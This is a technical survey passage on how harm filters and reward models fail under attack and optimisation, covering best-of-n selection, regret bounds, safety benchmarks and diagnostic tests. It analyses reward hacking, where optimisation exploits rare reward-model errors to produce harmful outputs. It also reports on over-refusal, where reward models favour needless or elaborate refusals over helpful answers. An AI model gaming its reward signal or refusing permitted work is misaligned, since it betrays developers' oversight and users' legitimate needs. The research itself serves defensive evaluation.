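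A convex loss can still work for a particular distribution. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some model has zero adversarial error, any loss calibrated in the ordinary sense leads to the lowest adversarial error. Zero adversarial error requires that annotators always agree, and that harmful and benign completions are far enough apart that no attacker can make a harmful one and a benign one identical.

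Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studies distributions that have a density. For these, minimising a convex calibrated loss under attack also minimises adversarial error if and only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. Suppose a filter receives one number per completion, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $-1$ for benign completions and 1 for harmful ones. Both kinds are equally common. Without an attacker, a cut-off at zero is wrong 15.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift each number by up to 0.5, the best filter still has its cut-off at zero, with an adversarial error of 30.9%, and minimising a convex calibrated loss under attack leads to this filter.

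The guarantee fails once the reach is 1 or more, because the attacker can then move both kinds of completion to the same place and no filter can do better than chance. With a reach of 1.2, the cut-off at zero has an adversarial error of 57.9%, which is worse than blocking everything or blocking nothing, each of which is wrong half the time. Because those two filters are tied for best, minimising a convex loss can lead to neither.

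Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the alternating-score distribution atypical, but it may be less so for harm filters. Attackers try to disguise harmful text as benign text, and when they succeed they create contested inputs where there were none. Frank also cites a distribution in which every harm probability is a fixed distance from one half before the attack and the best adversarial classifier is still not unique, so clear labels on ordinary outputs do not guarantee uniqueness. The exact condition does not strictly apply to texts, because a distribution over texts has no density.

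The paper also bounds the adversarial error when training stops short of the minimum. If every harm probability is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 under the best attack, the excess adversarial error is at most 20 times the excess worst-case logistic loss. Without an attacker, the factor is 3.8. An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore allows up to 40 percentage points of excess error with an attacker and about 8 without one, although Frank notes that the factor of 20 may not be the smallest possible.

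### Picking the best of 1,000

A developer can also select extreme outputs without any attacker. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ completions for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that for every prompt, 0.1% of completions are harmful and have higher rewards than all the others. The selected completion is harmful if any of the $n$ samples is in this 0.1%, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$.

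| Completions per prompt | Probability that the selected one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

These mistakes barely change the averages. If the reward model gives the harmful completions a harm score of $-5$, they add 0.1 percentage points to the error rate and 0.005 nats to the average logistic loss. The bound on excess error from the $\psi$-transform still holds, but it applies to the language model's ordinary outputs, not the selected ones.

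The calculation assumes that the mistakes are spread evenly over prompts. If they all came from 1% of prompts, the selected completion would be harmful for at most 1% of prompts, however large $n$ was.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can multiply the probability of any group of outputs by at most $n$. To guarantee that no more than 1% of selected outputs are misjudged at $n=1{,}000$, a developer therefore needs an error rate of at most 0.001% on ordinary outputs. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 labelled outputs, none of them misjudged. Testing the selected outputs directly takes far fewer labels. In the example, a developer who labels the winners for three prompts has a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, while the same chance would take about 3,000 labels on random outputs.

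### Low training error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem for reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error by its average absolute difference from the true reward on the training distribution, as a fraction of the true reward's range. They measure the result of optimisation by regret, which is the gap between the highest achievable average true reward and the one the trained model achieves, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest achievable. Regret is 0 for the best possible model and 1 for the worst.

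A low enough average error guarantees low regret if the training distribution covers every possible output. For a single prompt, suppose every completion has a probability of at least $d$ and the average error is $\delta$. The errors on any two different completions then add up to at most $\delta/d$, so the completion with the highest learned reward can fall short of the truly best one by at most that much. If the rarest completion has a probability of one in a billion, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an error below $10^{-10}$. No training run could achieve the error needed for long texts, because a completion of 100 words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

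For any fixed error, however small, some training distributions provably allow high regret. Suppose a group of bad completions has a total probability below $\delta$ in the training data, and a language model that writes only these has a regret of at least $L$. Suppose also that the learned reward is as high as possible for the bad completions and correct for all others. Its average error is below $\delta$, but a language model that writes only bad completions maximises it. Held-out comparisons would rarely reveal the problem, because a fraction below $2\delta$ of random pairs include a bad completion.

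The condition is easy to meet for language models. If there are a million bad completions, at least one has a probability of at most one in a million. But the theorem shows only that a reward model with low error and high regret exists. Whether training produces one depends on how the network generalises to rare outputs, which the theorem does not cover.

Fluri and colleagues find that penalising the language model for moving away from its original version does not remove the problem. Suppose 0.1% of completions are harmful and have a harm score of $-5$, and the rest score zero. Under the usual penalty, optimisation reweights completions by $e^{-f/\tau}$, which raises the harmful share to 13% at $\tau=1$ and to 96% under the weaker penalty of $\tau=0.5$.

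Rarer completions need a larger reward error to become common, but the required error grows slowly. A group that starts at 0.1% of outputs needs a reward advantage of $6.9\tau$ to reach half of all outputs, and a group that starts at one in a billion needs $20.7\tau$. Yet the rarer group contributes hundreds of thousands of times less to the average error.

### Ranking errors and policy gradient

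The results on regret assume that optimisation finds the outputs with the highest learned reward. But reinforcement learning for language models usually uses policy gradient methods, which change the model's probabilities in small steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some wrong rewards make little difference to these steps and that others help. The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple model in which each output has a fixed feature vector.

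In this model, an output's own effect on its probability is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. An output with a below-average reward generally loses probability, so overestimating a bad output's reward is usually harmless if the reward stays below average.

Errors on rare outputs also matter little early in policy gradient training. Suppose two outputs have feature vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the learned reward is higher by 1 for the first. The first output's probability takes 6.6 units of training time to reach 50% if it starts at 10%, but 506 units if it starts at 0.1%. Best-of-1,000 sampling has no such delay, so a reward model that is safe for a short policy gradient run may be unsafe for best-of-$n$ sampling.

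Shang and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, but it weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose rewards lie between $-1$ and 1 and feature vectors have length at most 1. The bound then guarantees that wrong rewards shift at most 1% of the probability after one unit of training time only if the affected outputs start with a total probability below $4.5\times10^{-7}$. For two units, the limit is $2\times10^{-11}$. In a real network, similar outputs also share features, so rewarding a common output can make a rare one more likely.

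A reward model's error can help when it stops training from settling on a mediocre output. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest $-1$. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, it gains nearly all the probability and training stalls. Wrongly lowering the mediocre output's reward to $-1$ lets the best output become dominant sooner, and the time saved grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks. A safety example might be a half-refusal that still reveals some dangerous details. A reward model that scores it no higher than full instructions makes a ranking error, but the error could keep the language model from settling on half-refusals. The opposite error, giving a harmful output a mediocre reward, can make training stall on that output even if a safe one has a higher reward.

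Their experiment with partial credit shows a similar effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one if each constraint earned half the reward, but learned both if only fully correct answers were rewarded. Partial credit worked better for some pairs of constraints, though. The result may matter for safety rewards, because adding a safety score to a helpfulness score gives partial credit to a needless refusal, while multiplying them gives it little or none.

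### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use these ideas to change how developers evaluate reward models. Each test example has one preferred completion, $x^+$, and one or more worse ones, $x_1,\dots,x_K$. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an example as correct if $x^+$ has the highest reward. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

$$\max_k R(x_k)\;<\;\max\{R(x^+),\,\bar V\},$$

where $R=-f$ is the reward and $\bar V$ is the average reward of the language model's own completions for that prompt. "Harm" here means harm to training, not harmful content. If the preferred completion has a reward of 0.2, a worse one has 0.5 and the average is 1, the ranking is wrong but the example counts as correct, because neither completion should gain probability. If the worse completion has a reward of 1.5, the example counts as an error.

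In one experiment, researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually lost less of the possible improvement. Giving more weight to examples with probable completions did not consistently help. But all the correlations between accuracy and improvement were below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.4 would arise by chance about one time in six, so the evidence from any one language model is weak. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about safety, because the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset.

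A reward model could also score 100% on harm-aware accuracy while ranking every test example backwards, as long as all the test completions had below-average rewards. This could happen if weaker language models wrote the completions.

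## How well current reward models separate harmful from benign completions

Most published tests of reward models measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of completions. On one widely used safety test, the best reward models of 2025 rank the right completion first about 97% of the time. The right completion in that test is always a full or partial refusal, so a reward model could score well by favoring refusals.

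### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 450 safety prompts, each with one completion that refuses the request, fully or in part, and three that comply. A reward model gets a point if it gives the refusal the highest reward, so guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues adapted the prompts and grading rules from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a language model should not simply carry out. They left out several categories on which opinions differ and checked every example by hand. Because most recent language models refused correctly, Malik and colleagues used a wide range of models to get completions that complied, including some models with weak safeguards, and added instructions that bypass safeguards.

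| Model | Type | Safety | All six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 96.9% | 75.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 96.7% | 84.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 90.9% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 88.1% | 79.5% |

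With 450 prompts, a score of 97% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the order of the top three is unreliable. The judges' scores may be too low because their providers' safety filters may have blocked some requests.

A reward model that only recognised refusals would score close to 100% on the safety prompts. One prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and any completion that supplies one counts as wrong, however useless or dangerous its instructions are. Malik and colleagues told the language models to make up answers to requests for private information, so an invented home address counts as wrong even though it reveals nothing. Compliance is never the right answer to a safety prompt, so the score doesn't measure whether a reward model also rewards needless refusals. The original *RewardBench* (2024) tested for both harmful compliance and needless refusals.

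A few of the answers are also questionable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six of the safety items. In one, the completion labeled correct refuses on copyright grounds to write a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*, while one labeled incorrect offers a short fan-fiction outline. A model that scores 96.7% gets only 15 prompts wrong, so the six doubtful items could account for a large part of its error.

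### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also includes harmless requests. In its safety domain, a reward model should prefer a refusal to an answer for 284 harmful prompts, and the reverse for 157 prompts that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 64% on the domain.

Each response comes in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The Easy score covers the three where the right response has the more elaborate style, the Normal score the three where the styles match, and the Hard score the three where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

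Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then retrained it twice with the same loss, reweighting the comparisons each time to make the model less sensitive to style. They chose the first set of weights to improve Hard accuracy overall and the second using a separate target for each domain.

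| Right response | Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Equal | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Refusal | First set | 92.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Refusal | Second set | 98.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Answer | Equal | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Answer | First set | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Answer | Second set | 94.6% | 93.2% | 84.7% |

With equal weights, the model scored an elaborate refusal above a plainer, helpful answer a quarter of the time. The first set of weights reduced this error but lowered accuracy to about chance on pairs of a detailed answer and a short refusal.

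Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop in Easy accuracy to 2,112 training pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which annotators had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The first set of weights gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. The weight was negative for 27% of them, which in this method swaps the label. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 cut the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points. The problem is easy to miss in the benchmark's headline numbers, because overall accuracy barely changed (66.9% with equal weights and 66.4% with the first set) and accuracy on the whole safety domain fell only from about 94.5% to 88.4%.

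Results from 2026 suggest that overall scores have stopped rising quickly. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench using a 27-billion-parameter model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was already in Malik and colleagues' table, scores 84.1% and 92.8%.

### Comparisons without an obvious refusal

Reward models can easily tell a refusal from a harmful answer. When Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted the correctness scores of one large reward model, the scores of right and wrong responses separated clearly only in the safety domain. Accuracy is lower on PKU-SafeRLHF, where people ranked two answers to the same question by harmlessness and neither answer had to be a refusal.

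*RM-OPD* (2026) tests generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of producing a score directly. It also uses RMB, a benchmark whose correct answers come from a language model judge.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB safety | Average of 16 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not trained as a reward model | 66.0% | 78.4% | 66.3% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 65.0% | 75.7% | 71.2% |
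| RM-OPD, one version | 72.1% | 73.9% | 75.4% |

The two trained reward models are better on average than the untrained model but worse on RMB's safety comparisons. The PKU-SafeRLHF figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators agree. These models also differ from the ones at the top of RewardBench 2, so the difference between 72% and 97% does not measure only how difficult the comparisons are.

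### Reward Auditor

Accuracy on clean text may not carry over to text with typos or unusual formatting. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested 26 models with ten kinds of change. Five alter the prompt by adding quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typos. The other five alter the responses by lengthening them, adding Markdown formatting, substituting synonyms, translating them, or combining translation with added length and formatting.

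For each pair of responses, the model's confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability it assigns to the correct one. Let $\Delta$ be the confidence before a change minus the confidence after it. The effect size is the mean of $\Delta$ divided by its standard deviation. If the change has no systematic effect, positive and negative values of $\Delta$ should be equally likely. Zang and colleagues therefore randomly flip the signs of the differences $B$ times and count how many times, $c$, the test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. Because they run ten tests per model, they adjust the significance thresholds to limit the share of false discoveries.

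Nearly all the models tested were fragile on the safety examples, and more so on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. They were much more stable on mathematics and code.

"Fragile" here means less confident, not necessarily wrong. Suppose a model's confidence on the 284 harmful prompts falls by 0.01 on average, from 0.99 to 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.02. That drop is highly significant (effect size 0.5, test statistic 8.4) even if every pair stays in the right order. In Zang and colleagues' data, the p-value and the change in accuracy were only loosely related. On harmful prompts, their correlation across models ranged from $-0.26$ to 0.45, depending on the kind of change.

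They argue that confidence nevertheless predicts the outcome of training better than accuracy does. Across ten reward models, the correlation between the measured risk and the language model's performance after training on altered text was $-0.88$, compared with $-0.26$ for the change in accuracy. But they chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to exaggerate a correlation, and they tested only general dialogue.

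### Over-confident probabilities and thresholds

Ranking accuracy also doesn't show how well a filter works if it blocks completions above a stated probability of harm. The calibration studies described earlier found that guard models tend to be over-confident. Those studies sorted predictions into bins, so their error figures depend partly on where the bins begin and end. Jiang and colleagues instead used a smoothed calibration error, which averages over nearby confidence levels.

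Over-confidence can leave decisions at a threshold of one half unchanged and still ruin those at any other threshold. Suppose a model's scores are three times the true log-odds of harm. It then states a probability of

$$q=\frac{\eta^3}{\eta^3+(1-\eta)^3}.$$

In the running example, the model gives the role-play insult a probability of 77% instead of 60%, and the frank advice about drug doses 7% instead of 30%. Its calibration error is 8.8%, about the same as for the best of the 13 guard models in *Safety Reconstructed*.

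At a threshold of 50%, every decision is still optimal. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%, and there the filter passes the drug advice it should block. The average weighted error per output rises from 0.33 to 0.83, because the stated threshold of 10% acts as a true threshold of 32%. The order of the scores is still correct, so a developer can fix the filter by lowering the stated threshold to 0.14%. Finding that value takes labelled examples near the threshold, because the average calibration error doesn't show where the errors are or whether the scores are too high or too low.

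### Benchmark scores and the choice of loss

Benchmark scores alone do not isolate the effect of the training loss, because models trained with the same loss can score very differently. Malik and colleagues trained all their reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, yet safety accuracy ranged from 78.4% to 92.0% among the best models for each combination of starting model and training data. Training settings mattered as much. With one starting model, one dataset and three passes over the data, safety accuracy was 82.2% at a low learning rate and 64.9% at a high one. For a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B, a second pass lowered safety accuracy from 88.0% to 78.4%, although the average over all domains rose slightly. Differences in starting model, data or training settings could easily explain a gap of a few points between two published reward models.

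Liu, Yao and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by testing two kinds of reward model trained on the same data. One has a layer that outputs a score, and the other uses DPO, where the score depends on how much more likely the trained model makes a completion than the original language model did. DPO was more accurate on RM-Bench with all four training datasets, for example 62.1% compared with 60.1% after training on HH-RLHF. But both kinds minimise a logistic loss of the score difference, so the comparison tests the form of the score rather than the loss. The accuracy also covers all domains of RM-Bench, not just safety.

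Nishimori and colleagues' digit experiment varied only the loss. With correct labels, the logistic and hinge losses ranked about equally well, and the ramp loss did slightly better. Their experiments with language models measured helpfulness, so they don't show how much the loss matters for separating harmful from benign completions.

### Finding the cause of an error

A developer whose filter or reward model makes too many mistakes can narrow down the cause with a series of tests. The theory in the earlier sections predicts the result of each test.

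The developer compares the average surrogate loss on the training data with the loss on held-out data from the same source. A much lower training loss suggests memorisation, which more labels or fewer passes over the data should reduce. If both losses are high, the developer can train a larger model. If both losses then fall, the original model class was too limited. If they don't, the labels may be contested, which keeps even the best possible model's loss high. A low loss on held-out data but a high loss on data from actual use suggests that the two distributions differ. If the surrogate loss is close to its minimum but the error rate is well above the best that the model class can achieve, the surrogate may be the problem.

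A high error rate with a high AUC means the model ranks completions well but the cut-off is wrong. This is common after training on comparisons alone, because the comparison loss doesn't determine the zero point. It can also happen when the share of harmful outputs has changed. A low error rate with a poor AUC suggests a problem with the loss, particularly the hinge loss, which can give very different completions the same score. If both measures are poor, the model class or the labels are more likely causes. The developer should also calculate the AUC separately for completions of the same prompt, since a model that only recognises dangerous prompts can have a high overall AUC.

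**Logistic and hinge losses on the same features.** To isolate the effect of the loss, the developer can freeze the network and train two final layers on the same harm labels, one with each loss. Both problems are convex and both losses are calibrated, so a flexible enough model should make nearly the same decisions with either. If the error rates clearly differ, the cause is probably the loss combined with a limited model class, and the difference should shrink when the developer trains more layers. If the error rates are similar but the hinge loss gives a lower AUC, the loss affects only the ranking. If both fits are equally bad, switching losses will not help.

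This test needs more data than the usual benchmarks provide. Suppose the two fits disagree on 3% of completions and one is right in two-thirds of those cases. Their error rates then differ by one percentage point, and that difference reaches two standard errors only with about 1,200 labelled completions.

The developer can choose a new cut-off on one half of a carefully labelled set and measure the error rate on the other half. The best cut-off helps identify the cause of the errors. If half the training data were harmful but only 1% of outputs are harmful in use, the best cut-off should be near 4.6 on the log-odds scale, so a value close to that suggests that the change in the harmful share is the cause. If the harmful share is the same and both kinds of error count equally, a best cut-off below zero suggests that the original annotators missed harms. Very different best cut-offs for different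 subjects suggest that the errors come from the constants that training on comparisons leaves undetermined. If no cut-off helps, the scores are in the wrong order, and the cause is more likely to be the model class or label errors that depend on the content.

**Cycles in the comparisons.** For a model trained on comparisons, the developer can collect several judgements on each pair in a set of three completions. If the three majority preferences form a cycle, no single score can agree with all of them, whichever loss is used. A cycle indicates that the labels contain more than one idea of harm, although some cycles arise by chance. Annotators who choose at random, with an odd number of judgements per pair, produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Even without cycles, the loss can lead to a wrong ranking, as in the shoplifting example, where the logistic loss reversed the majority order. A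 large curl without a cycle therefore points to a mismatch between the loss and the annotators.

To find out whether the reward model or the original labels are wrong, careful annotators can relabel a sample of the completions on which the two disagree, without seeing either verdict. If the annotators mostly agree with the model, the original labels were wrong. If they mostly agree with the original labels, the model is wrong because of its model class, its loss or its training data. If they split evenly, the completions are contested and no model could do much better.

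They should also relabel some cases where the model and the labels agree, because annotators and the model can miss the same harms. Suppose a model disagrees with 70 of 1,000 labels, and relabeling shows it was right in 30 of them. Its error rate seems to fall from 7% to 4%. But if the model and the original labels were both wrong in 2% of the other 930 cases, the true error rate is about 5.9%.

**Outputs that the model selects.** Finally, the developer labels the completions that win best-of-$n$ sampling, or those the language model writes after reinforcement learning. A much higher error rate on these than on random outputs suggests that the distribution is the cause, and that selection is picking out the reward model's rare mistakes. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the error rate should then also rise with $n$. Harm-aware accuracy can give some indication of this before a full training run,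 but it doesn't replace labels on the selected outputs.

How well a reward model works also depends on the method used to select outputs. Malik and colleagues used two of their reward models with the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The one based on Llama scored 72.9% on RewardBench 2, and the one based on Tulu scored 49.8%. In best-of-16 sampling, the Llama-based model gave better results on general tasks, averaging 56.4 compared with 48.0. In reinforcement learning, the Tulu-based model did better, with 60.2 compared with 54.5. None of these tasks measured safety, but a similar reversal could happen with harm scores, so the test outputs should come from the selection method the developer plans to use.
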